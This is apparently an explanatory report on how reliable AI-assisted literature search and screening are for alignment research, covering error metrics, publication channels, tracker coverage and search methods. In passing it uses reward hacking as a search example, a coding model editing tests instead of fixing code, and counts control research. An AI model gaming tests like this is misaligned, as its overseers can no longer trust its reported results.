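# Reliability of AI-Assisted Literature Search and Synthesis for Alignment Research

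## How an AI-assisted literature review works and how its errors are counted

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It ranges from experiments on trained models to mathematical and philosophical arguments about agents, and researchers publish it in conference proceedings, on preprint servers and on web forums. Anyone who enters the field, plans an experiment or writes a survey has to find out what others have already done. More and more people use language models for part of this work, such as searching for, sorting, labelling and summarising papers. Some AI agents now run alignment experiments and also search the literature for them.

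AI-assisted literature review is attractive mostly because it saves labour. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an experienced reader, judging about two abstracts a minute, would need about 83 hours to screen 10,000 of them, while a current language model would need three and a half minutes and cost about $41. The quality of the result depends on which papers the model misses and what it gets wrong about the rest.

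Most measurements of the reliability of AI-assisted literature review come from medicine and software engineering, because researchers there write systematic reviews. These are literature reviews that follow a written search method and inclusion rules and aim to find every relevant study. A finished systematic review produces a list of papers that researchers can use to score a tool. Alignment has few such lists, so many of the numbers below come from other fields.

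### The stages

In the first stage, collection, a person or a program gathers records (title, abstract, authors, date, sometimes the full text) from journals, preprint servers and websites into one database. Later stages can work only with what is in this database. Li and colleagues point out that commercial literature tools tend to run on their own collections and give users little control over them.

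Search takes a question and returns a list of candidate papers from the collection. It may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing texts so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Reviewers usually make the query broad on purpose and remove irrelevant papers later. One search by Li and colleagues, on machine learning in concrete research, returned 14,595 papers.

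Citation chasing starts from papers the reviewer already knows are relevant. It follows their references back to earlier work and their citations forward to later work. This finds more candidate papers, some of which may never have been in the collection.

Screening means checking each candidate paper's title and abstract against the inclusion rules, then keeping or rejecting the paper. Formal reviews then screen the full text of the papers that remain. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed 25 medical reviews, in which about 18% of candidates passed the abstract round and 5.5% passed both rounds.

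Classification assigns each paper that passes screening to a field or subfield. In alignment, the two stages tend to overlap, since "is this alignment research?" is often the inclusion rule, and such rules have unclear boundaries. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) describes a review limited to studies in the "software industry". A language model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks, but the researcher wanted to include it because they counted any company that develops software.

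Synthesis turns the labelled papers into tables, summaries and claims with citations. A summary may cite a real paper for something the paper does not show, or cite a paper that does not exist, so a checker has to count these errors claim by claim. The earlier stages differ because each one either keeps or drops a paper, so the same measures can be used for all of those stages.

A research agent is a language model that runs several of these stages in a loop, planning searches, reading the results and searching again before it answers. Unless it logs what it rejects, an outsider can score only its final list and cannot tell which stage lost a paper.

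### Counting errors with one table

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are relevant. "Relevant" means relevant according to a reference standard, the list or labels (usually made by people) against which somebody scores the tool. The tool's decisions fall into four cells:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 190 (true positives, TP) | 980 (false positives, FP) | 1,170 |
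| Rejected | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 8,820 (true negatives, TN) | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The basic measures all come from these cells:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant papers that the tool keeps: TP / (TP + FN) = 190 / 200 = 95%.
- Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it correctly rejects: TN / (TN + FP) = 8,820 / 9,800 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of the kept papers that are relevant: TP / (TP + FP) = 190 / 1,170 = 16%.
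- Prevalence is the share of relevant papers among all candidates: (TP + FN) / all = 200 / 10,000 = 2%.

A tool with 95% recall and 90% specificity sounds good, yet five of every six papers it keeps are irrelevant. The reason is that 10% of a very large pile of irrelevant papers outnumbers 95% of a small pile of relevant ones. Now give the same tool 10,000 candidates of which 2,000 are relevant. It keeps 1,900 relevant papers and 800 irrelevant ones, and precision rises to 70%, although the tool has not changed at all. In general, with recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*,

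precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

*CARF* (2026), a paper on training a language model to screen literature, reports a measured case between these two. Of the 1,000 papers in its test set, 166 were relevant. The model reached 96.4% recall, 85.7% specificity and 57.3% precision.

In real reviews, relevant papers are often a very small share of the candidates. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) used three medical reviews as test material. The human reviewers had kept between 0.9% and 3.6% of candidates after reading abstracts, and between 0.1% and 1.0% after reading full texts. In the largest review, they kept 25 of 21,116 papers after the full-text stage. The tool in the example above would return roughly 24 of those 25, along with about 2,100 others. Precision in one review is therefore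 a poor guide to precision in another unless the prevalence is similar. Recall and specificity carry over better, though they also vary with how hard the papers are to judge.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure and the worst one here. The example tool is right on 9,010 of 10,000 papers, or 90.1%, but a program that rejected everything without reading it would be right on 98%. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) found the same problem in real data. It reanalysed the decisions of nine language models on a software engineering review with 9,695 candidate papers, 515 of them relevant. The most accurate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 94.4% but missed 63.3% of the relevant papers. Rejecting everything would have scored 94.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 81.7%, but it missed 5.8% of the relevant papers. Of the 29 evaluations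 of screening models that *LLM4SCREENLIT* examined, 17 reported accuracy.

Balanced accuracy and the F1 score are two common substitutes for accuracy that work better. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The example tool scores 92.5% on it, and the program that rejects everything scores 50%. The F1 score combines precision and recall, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Because it includes precision, it changes with prevalence, and the example tool scores 0.28 at 2% prevalence and 0.81 at 20%.

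Cohen's kappa answers a slightly different question, namely how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Two people who both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Kappa subtracts that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept papers at random at their usual rate. From the table, treating the tool and the reference standard as the two labellers, *p*ₒ is 0.901. The tool keeps 11.7% of papers and the reference standard 2%, so *p*ₑ = 0.117 × 0.02 + 0.883 × 0.98 = 0.868, and kappa is 0.25. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement that looks poor, for a tool that found 95% of what it should have found. At 20% prevalence its kappa is 0.75.

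The effect also appears among human reviewers. In *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* (2026), a medical systematic review, pairs of reviewers agreed on 83% to 99% of abstracts, but kappa was only slight to fair for most pairs because reviewers rarely voted to include an abstract. Madeyski and colleagues would reserve kappa for comparing two labellers who may both be wrong, and use recall where there is a trustworthy standard. Kappa is hard to interpret unless the prevalence of inclusions is also reported.

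### How losses multiply

All these measures describe one stage, while a reader of the finished review cares about the whole chain. Take 100 relevant papers. If the collection covers 85% of them, 85 go forward. If the search finds 80% of those, 68 become candidates. If screening keeps 95% of the candidates, about 65 reach the synthesis:

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.646.

No single stage looks alarming, and a third of the literature is gone.

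Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the papers the previous stage passed on. If the search's 80% were measured against the whole literature, it would already account for papers missing from the collection, and the overall rate would be 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Published figures do not always state the denominator clearly. Multiplying rates from different studies is also risky, because papers found by a keyword search tend to use the standard vocabulary in their abstracts and may well be easier to screen than the average relevant paper.

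A perfect screening tool in this example would raise the total only from 65 papers to 68, so improving the screener achieves little while collection and search still miss 32. Adding a second way to find the same papers helps far more than refining the first. If citation chasing recovered half of the 32 papers lost before screening, 84 would reach the screener and it would keep about 80. Working out what a search has missed when no complete list exists is a separate problem with its own methods.

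### How often human reviewers miss papers

A tool that misses 5% of relevant papers at screening has to be judged against a baseline, usually human reviewers, but humans also wrote the reference standard.

The cleanest measurement is a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. It assigned 280 people on an online platform to sets of 100 medical abstracts and collected 24,942 decisions. Single reviewers had a recall of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%, while pairs had a recall of 97.5% and a specificity of 68.7%. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would miss 1.8% of the relevant abstracts (13.4% of 13.4%), which is close to the 2.5% that pairs missed. However, pairs also kept nearly a third of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with about a fifth for single reviewers.

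Other pairs have found a much smaller share of the relevant papers. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2026), graduate-level researchers working in traditional pairs screened 32,357 records from five reviews and found 81.7% of the relevant papers, with a specificity of 98.1%. According to the preprint of the same title, the reference standard was the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening. Stricter screening probably explains part of the gap between 97.5% and 81.7%. On the 10,000 candidates of the worked example, pairs like those in the trial would keep 195 relevant papers and about 3,070 irrelevant ones, while pairs like Cao's would keep 163 and about 190. "As good as a human" can mean as good as either kind of pair, and a comparison that gives recall without specificity doesn't show which.

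A reviewer's experience also affects how many studies they miss. In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019) pooled four evaluations in which nine reviewers had screened alone. The median proportion of studies missed was 5% overall, 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones. Individual results ranged from 0% to 58%, the highest from a reviewer who missed 11 of 19 studies. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* (2021) summarises three older studies in which individual reviewers' recall ranged from 47% to 90%.

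Wang and colleagues have the largest sample, some 279,000 decisions on abstracts, and report an error rate of 10.76%. They count a decision as an error if it disagrees with the final list. This includes keeping an abstract that the full text later rules out, so the rate is not the share of relevant papers lost. In their reviews one vote was enough to keep a paper, so every paper on the final list had at least one correct vote out of two. Decisions on those papers made up 5.5% of the total, and wrong rejections can be at most half of that, or 2.75% of all decisions. Roughly three quarters or more of the errors must therefore be papers wrongly kept. If both reviewers wrongly rejected a paper, it never reached the final list, so no study of this kind can count those errors.

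All of this evidence comes from medicine, where the inclusion criteria can name a patient group, a treatment and an outcome. Reviews of alignment work need vaguer criteria, such as whether a paper on reward models is really about alignment. The closest measured case is a psychology review on the social meaning of gaze, in which reviewers had to judge how each paper conceived of its subject. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) describe the screening in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. The review's lead screened 1,131 records alone, and four trained assistants split the same list between them. The lead found 82.9% of the eligible papers, the assistants found 82.3%, and together they found 98.1%. The lead and the assistants agreed on 72.8% of records, with a kappa of 0.447. Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reviewer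 reliability of human literature reviewing*, found a higher average kappa of 0.82 for abstract screening in reviews of clinical trials. However, only twelve reviews reported the figure, and teams with low agreement have little reason to report theirs.

The recall figures of Figalová and colleagues are, if anything, too high, because they checked the full text only of papers that at least one of four screening procedures (two human, two by language models) had kept. A relevant paper that all four rejected is missing from the denominator. For alignment, then, a reasonable human benchmark is that one careful reader finds somewhat over 80% of the relevant papers, and that two readers find well over 90% if they keep every paper that either one selects. The 97.5% from the trial is better read as the recall of pairs who screen for well-defined questions and include papers generously.

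### What a missed paper costs

The two kinds of error in the table have different consequences. A wrongly kept paper takes time to dismiss. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 0.9 minutes for an abstract and 7 minutes for a full text, so dismissing the 980 wrongly kept papers in the worked example would take about 15 hours from abstracts or 114 hours from full texts. A wrongly rejected paper takes no further time, but usually nobody looks at it again.

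One way to handle this is to decide how much worse it is to miss a paper than to wrongly keep one. Madeyski and colleagues count a missed paper as ten times as bad. They admit that they have no independent reason for choosing ten, and they say that the weight should depend on the type of review. Their data show how much the results depend on this choice. Another team in their sample used thirty.

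For a quick orientation, the rate may be close to one. Somebody who wants the main positions in a debate loses little when one of several similar papers is missing, and gains a lot from a short list. At a rate of one to one, the best choice for the 9,695-paper review is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that looked so bad above. It kept 402 papers, and nearly half were relevant. Medical reviewers make a similar allowance when they work against a deadline. They often let one person screen alone, which saves about 60% of the screening time according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (2022). The allowance is safe only if the missed papers are scattered. A tool that drops a whole school of thought because its papers use different words will badly mislead a newcomer, whatever the tool's recall.

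A full survey makes claims about the literature as a whole, including how much work exists on a question and where the gaps are. There is some direct evidence on how many studies a review can miss before its results change. For seven of the single screenings that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected, researchers had recalculated the review's statistical results without the missed studies. The results barely changed when the reviewer had missed 11% or less, but changed substantially in the three cases where the reviewer had missed 17%, 19% and 58%. Seven cases are few, and the same person did all three of those screenings, but the 35% lost in the chain above is well within that range. At ten to one, GPT-4o becomes the best choice on the 9,695-paper review. It found 485 of the 515 relevant papers and left its user 1,743 irrelevant ones to discard.

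A novelty check is the use most sensitive to missed papers. A researcher, or an automated agent choosing its next experiment, wants to know whether anyone has already done the same work, and overlooking a single paper can make the answer wrong. Average recall matters here only as the chance of finding that paper. If exactly one precedent exists, a chain with 65% recall misses it about one time in three. If three exist and the chain misses them independently, it misses all three about 4% of the time. But three papers on the same unusual idea may well use the same unusual terms, in which case one search can miss them all.

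Checking a model's rejections by hand can mean reading hundreds of irrelevant abstracts for each relevant paper recovered. In the 9,695-paper review, GPT-4o correctly rejected 7,437 irrelevant papers and wrongly rejected 30 relevant ones, a ratio of about 248 to 1. A researcher who would rather read 250 more abstracts than spend months repeating a finished experiment should read every abstract that model rejects.

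## Where alignment research is published and what automated collection misses

Literature tools are prone to missing alignment papers because researchers publish in many places, some outside the databases these tools search. A researcher who distrusts a screening model can reread the papers it rejected, but papers that never entered the database aren't among them, and nobody at a later stage will notice that they are missing.

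### The channels

Most alignment papers appear on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Many also appear at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three large machine-learning conferences, or at their workshops.

A lot of alignment research appears only on LessWrong, a discussion site, or the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical alignment research. Posts there range from a few paragraphs of speculation to complete experimental reports, and the best objection to a post is sometimes in its comments.

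AI companies publish research on their own blogs. They usually also release a system card with a major model, a report on how they tested it that may include tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour. A single system card can contain several alignment experiments, but an index that stores one record per document will have at most one title for all of them, so a search for a particular experiment may well fail.

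Some results circulate first in talks. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a report by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a two-day meeting of over 300 researchers just before NeurIPS, with talks on topics including safety cases and interpretability. Researchers also exchange shared documents, chat messages and internal company reports, most of which outsiders cannot collect.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (the Shallow Review) gives a rough idea of what a collection limited to papers would miss. It is an annual survey compiled by hand by Arb Research, a research consultancy. Of the 34 outputs it lists under capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, about a dozen are forum posts or newsletter articles. Under "Aligning what?", which covers work that looks beyond the single AI agent to institutions and cultures, most entries are essays and one is a recorded interview.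 The long list on red-teaming, where researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, consists mostly of papers. A collection limited to papers would therefore miss some topics almost entirely while looking nearly complete on others.

### How much arXiv holds, and its new limits

Even arXiv, the easiest channel to collect from, has become hard to read in full. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own figures for September submissions, which rose from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026, so they roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. The total stood at 2,980,812 on March 12, 2026, according to arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026). Growth has been fastest in fields close to alignment. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent policies, notes that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in the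 two years to September 2026.

Alignment papers are a tiny share of arXiv submissions. The Shallow Review has about 800 links for one year, or 67 a month. Even if all of these were arXiv papers, they would make up only about 0.3% of submissions at the September 2024 rate. A model with 95% recall and 99% specificity that read every submission would keep about 63 of the 67 each month, along with about 205 irrelevant papers at the September 2024 rate or 400 at the September 2026 rate. Collectors therefore tend to filter submissions by keyword, subject category or author before a model reads anything, and each of those filters also misses some relevant papers.

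On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools and improves its moderation. The September submissions alone had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, and points out that rejected papers count towards the cap.

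Two earlier changes limit who can post to arXiv and what they can post. Since January 21, 2026, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). In computer science, arXiv now also posts review articles only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, quotes arXiv's complaint that many of these were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reports that the rule also covers position papers but not ordinary research papers.

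These rules could change what automated collection finds. Alignment researchers write many position papers and surveys, and some newcomers to the field work outside universities and may not know an established author. People whom arXiv turns away can post on a forum or a personal site instead. A tracker that reads only arXiv would then show a slowdown even though the work had only moved elsewhere. Two months after the cap began, it is too early to say whether this is happening.

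Collection can also fail for technical reasons. In *Rate limit issue*, Maltzan (June 2026) told users of arXiv's programming interface that for several days it had at times responded slowly, returned errors and refused requests too quickly. A program that treats a refused request as an empty result will have a gap in its database for those days, even though its log looks normal.

### What indexes and trackers cover

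Many literature tools query a large index such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar instead of gathering papers themselves. The "Librarian" component of *Agentic paper review release*, an AI reviewing tool from the United Nations University, searches Semantic Scholar, arXiv and other databases to judge whether a paper is new. If the closest precedent is a LessWrong post, this kind of search can easily miss it, and the paper will look original.

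All three indexes are built around scholarly publications. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar draw heavily on publishers' records and on repositories such as arXiv, so conference papers and preprints are within their scope. A forum post has no publisher and usually no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to papers, so it tends to appear in such an index, if at all, only as an entry in the bibliography of a paper that cites it. Google Scholar crawls the web for pages that look like academic articles, so it picks up some reports from company and personal sites. General research agents with web access can open forum posts and system cards, but only those that their search engine ranks highly.

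The size of an index doesn't show what share of alignment research it covers. Measuring that share requires drawing a random sample from a list compiled independently of the index, looking up each item, and reporting the results separately for papers, forum posts and company reports. One overall percentage would mislead, because an index could hold nearly every paper and hardly any posts. Broad coverage can also let in fabricated papers. HKUST Library's guidance on AI in research cites a 2024 study by Haider, Söderström, Ekström and Rödl that found over 130 GPT-fabricated papers in Google Scholar.

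Several people have built trackers for AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment. *The Guardrail* pulls new papers from arXiv every day, has a language model tag them, and adds papers from NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2025. Its developer thinks the model "catches most things" but gives no recall figure. Such a figure would cover only papers from those three sources.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a larger collection. Its developer asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for as many safety papers and existing lists of papers as it could find, which gave about 350. The developer then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000. The developer warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything not on arXiv, favours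 the topics of the starting papers, and probably has too few papers from 2020 and 2021.

Readers of the announcement quickly noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published influential early work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). It also lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. A former member of that team explained that the arXiv versions of its papers have almost no citations, apparently because people cite the web versions. The papers were therefore missing from the database even though the team's work is well known.

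Forum posts were even harder to find. The developer's first search found a couple, "clearly not enough", and the developer could not think of a systematic way to find more. Another commenter pointed to the Alignment Research Dataset, an open collection that includes forum posts. One of its maintainers replied that the public copy was out of date and that the code did not yet gather comments.

### A count of conference papers

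Conference proceedings are the easiest source to collect in full, because each conference publishes a list of the papers it accepted. In 2026 a public tracker used those lists to classify all 55,794 papers from the main programmes of ICLR and ICML for 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS for 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total, as AI safety. The AI safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

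The tracker also assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Only 9 are on control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert the safety measures around it. Only 5 are on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour.

The Shallow Review lists 22 control outputs for a single year, far more than these figures would lead a reader to expect. Part of the difference certainly comes from the venues each source covers. The Shallow Review includes workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The tracker leaves these out, and its makers warn that much safety research appears there.

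Neighbouring subfields show that definitions matter as well:

| Subfield | Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | Shallow Review, Dec 2024–Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 22 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 (chain of thought only) |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 10 |

Venue alone doesn't explain why the tracker has so few control papers, since it has 33 times as many safeguards papers as the Shallow Review. The two projects evidently file similar papers under different headings. A paper about a monitor that catches a model sabotaging code could count as control, monitoring, safeguards or red-teaming. The tracker's model had to assign it to one category, whereas the Shallow Review can list it under several. Moving 13 of the tracker's 252 papers on safeguards and monitoring to control would bring its control total to 22, though that total would still cover more than seven years.

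Model organisms raise the same difficulty. The Shallow Review has no heading for them, but it lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Many of those experiments involve model organisms by any ordinary definition. The Shallow Review's lists are also selections, headed "Some outputs", so even 22 is not a full count of a year's control research.

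The totals alone cannot show how much of the control gap comes from venue and how much from definitions. Looking up each of the 22 outputs in the tracker's searchable table would show this. Outputs missing from the table were lost because of where they were published, while those listed under another heading were classified differently. Until somebody does this check, the 9 is best read as the number of conference papers whose abstracts one language model classified as closer to control than to any other category.

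Collecting only the publications of known safety organisations, a common shortcut, would have missed roughly five of every six safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, at least on the tracker's fairly broad definition of safety. The tracker's makers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link for about 600. For 2026, they confirmed links for 150 of 954 papers, or 16%. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which barely changes the result.

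Even with complete lists of accepted papers, a search by title failed to find the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, because their authors had changed the titles between submission and publication.

### How the Shallow Review collected its papers

Arb Research's Shallow Review is the most fully described attempt to cover all the public channels. It combined software, language models and much manual work. The review covers technical work from November 30, 2024 to November 30, 2025 and leaves out policy, misuse and several other subjects. The team calls it shallow because its members are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

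The team started from several kinds of source, so that one could catch what another missed:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post with the "AI" tag
- link collections that four individuals maintain
- conference and workshop pages, and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter

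The list includes "steerability" because some academics use the term for work that others would call alignment. When the team searched arXiv for "alignment" alone, they had to filter out papers on sequence alignment, a technique for comparing strings such as DNA.

The team gathered about 300 links by hand, then built software to crawl pages. It used language models to extract details such as titles, discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to research agendas. The team gave the models one simple task at a time and reports that it watched the results closely, but it still found that "AI scrapes miss lots of things" and that the filtering step had "systematic omissions". It does not report the rate of these omissions or which kinds of work the model tended to drop.

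The team responded by rereading and reclassifying all the links by hand. However, a language model had already filtered these links, with settings meant to make it cautious about discarding anything. A paper that the model wrongly discarded could be restored only if somebody knew of it and added it by hand. People added many papers this way, so the pipeline had missed a fair amount, but how much was still missing afterwards is unknown.

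A language model did worse at organising the material than at filtering it. The team asked one to revise its taxonomy of research agendas from the bottom up to fit the collected papers, and judged the results not very good. It was no more satisfied with automatic clustering. People eventually drew up about 70 agendas, starting from the previous year's list, and kept splitting and merging them as they wrote.

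Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety then reviewed the roughly 80-page draft. After revising it, the team asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts closest to their expertise. It also contacted people working on most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year, in case it had missed something. Few surveys of a fast-moving field get this much checking, and the team still warns readers not to treat a missing paper or researcher as strong evidence of irrelevance.

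The survey team says it tries to include early and hard-to-describe research but mostly captures work "you can write a paper on already". It looked for published criticisms of each agenda through LessWrong's backlinks, Google Scholar's "cited by" lists, a web tool that finds incoming links, and manual searches, but still calls its coverage of them "likely severely lacking". A newcomer who relies on the survey will therefore learn more about what each group is doing than about the reasons to doubt it.

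The team's figures for the collection do not quite agree. *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, mentions 3,300 candidate links, but also a raw scrape of "2000+" links, of which about 700 were included, and a finished survey of about 800. People may have added the other 100 or so by hand. The page does not explain the lower scrape figure, which may be an earlier count or a count without duplicates. Depending on the starting figure, between 21% and 35% of the scraped links ended up in the survey.

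There are fewer distinct works than links, because a paper can be deliberately listed under several agendas and some repeats look accidental. *Safety by Measurement*, a survey of evaluation methods, appears twice in the same list, once under its authors' forum names and once under their full names. A program that removes duplicates by comparing titles and authors together would keep both.

Earlier editions had far fewer links, about 200 in 2023 and 300 in 2024. The team explains the jump to 800 in 2025 by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360. On that assumption, a search with the previous year's effort would have found 45% of the 800 links. If the field instead doubled, as the number of safety papers in the conference tracker did between 2024 and 2025, the figure would be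 75%. Neither estimate accounts for a possible change in the team's standards for inclusion. Still, both suggest that a careful search by knowledgeable people can miss a quarter or more of what a more determined search would find.

### Invented titles in a checked list

Soon after publication, a reader reported a different kind of error in the survey's entry on "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", a research programme at the company AE Studio. The entry listed three outputs with links to real work, but no existing paper or post had any of the listed titles. One of the titles was "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The reader, who was involved in the research, described the titles as plausible composites of its themes.

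The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which the reader could not find. Its link contained "example-critique", evidently a placeholder that a language model had written and nobody had replaced.

The team has since corrected the entry. Its page on the survey's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, now lists three real titles, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and no critique. The line for critiques is blank in the forum version.

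Three invented titles among roughly 800 links would be a rate below half a percent. That is a minimum, because the errors were found when someone who knew the work personally read one entry out of about 70, and that reader wondered how many other sections had the problem. The usual automatic check, testing whether each link opens, would have caught the placeholder but passed all three invented titles. Catching those requires comparing each listed title with the title on the linked page.

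A check of titles alone would miss some errors that remain in the Shallow Review. Its entry on synthetic data names Jiaxin Wen and Nevan Wichers among the people working on the topic. Wen is the first author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and Wichers of *Inoculation Prompting*, but the list of outputs just below credits both papers to other people. The titles are real, but the software may have fetched details from the wrong records. Searching the list by author for Wen or Wichers would not turn up these papers, even though the team had collected both.

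The correction to the AE Studio entry began as a comment on the forum version of the survey. A tool that copied the original post without its comments and never revisited the page would still have the invented titles, with no sign that anyone had questioned them.

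## Searching by keyword, by meaning and with research agents

A search can miss a paper that is in the database, often because the paper uses different words from the query. Suppose a researcher wants everything written on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. For instance, a coding model might edit a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Many authors call this specification gaming. Others write about reward tampering, which usually refers only to cases where the model interferes with whatever computes its reward. Some papers describe the behaviour without using any of these terms.

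### Boolean keyword search

A Boolean search returns records that contain particular words, combined with AND, OR and NOT. A search of titles and abstracts for "reward hacking" will miss any paper whose abstract uses only "specification gaming". The usual remedy is to list the synonyms:

"reward hacking" OR "specification gaming" OR "reward tampering"

This works only for names the researcher already knows. It would still miss an abstract about a coding model that "special-cases the unit tests". Adding "reward AND exploit" might catch some such papers, but it would also return many ordinary reinforcement learning papers, where "exploiting" means acting on what an agent has already learned.

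Getting a search's breadth right is hard in machine learning generally. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, tried one search that missed the foundational papers on model architectures and another that returned about 865,000 records, far too many to screen. Its final search returned 126,244 records from arXiv and DBLP, a computer-science index. Even so, the review counts 41 records that a database search alone would have missed.

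Results also depend on which parts of a document the database covers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) looked for articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers the full text, returned 183. Similarly, an alignment researcher who searches for "reward hacking" only in titles, abstracts and keywords would miss a paper on coding agents that mentions it only in the results section.

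Language models can turn a user's request into a search query. Kiepura, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Literature discovery with natural language queries*, put 60 requests to the free versions of nine discovery platforms, including Google Scholar, Elicit, Perplexity and ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Half the requests specified details such as author, venue and year, and half asked for papers containing a rare combination of keywords. Google Scholar's F1 score was 0.02 on the requests with publication details and 0.44 on the keyword requests when they were entered as ordinary sentences. The scores rose to 0.79 and 0.96 when GPT-4o-mini first turned the requests into structured queries. ChatGPT, searching directly, scored 0.55 and 0.13.

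The test suits keyword search. For the first half, the team had used publishers' own search engines to find the target papers, and for the second half it counted any paper with all the keywords as correct. The result therefore shows that a model can turn a precise request into a precise query, but not whether a model asked about reward hacking would also search for "specification gaming".

### Embedding search

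An embedding search treats each embedding as a vector. It ranks papers by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector **q** and the vector **d** of each paper's title and abstract:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖).

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. A paper on specification gaming should rank high for a query about reward hacking even if the two share no words. The paper about unit tests might also rank high.

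Searching by meaning also has weaknesses. Every paper in the index gets a score, so the user has to decide where to stop reading. In a search for reward hacking, papers on neighbouring subjects, such as how to design a reward function, also score well. And since one vector represents a whole abstract, the vector for a paper that covers reward hacking in a single experiment will probably be closer to the paper's main subject than to reward hacking.

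Agarwal, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, compared keyword search with search by meaning, using models of the GPT-4 generation. They searched using the abstracts of arXiv papers from August and December 2023, and measured what share of each paper's references appeared in the top 100 results. Keyword search of Semantic Scholar, with three queries written by a language model, found 6.1% in the August set and 5.1% in the December set. SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific papers, found 8.3% and 6.8%. A hybrid of the two found 9.8% and 8.2%, so the methods find partly different papers, but the hybrid still missed more than 90% of the references.

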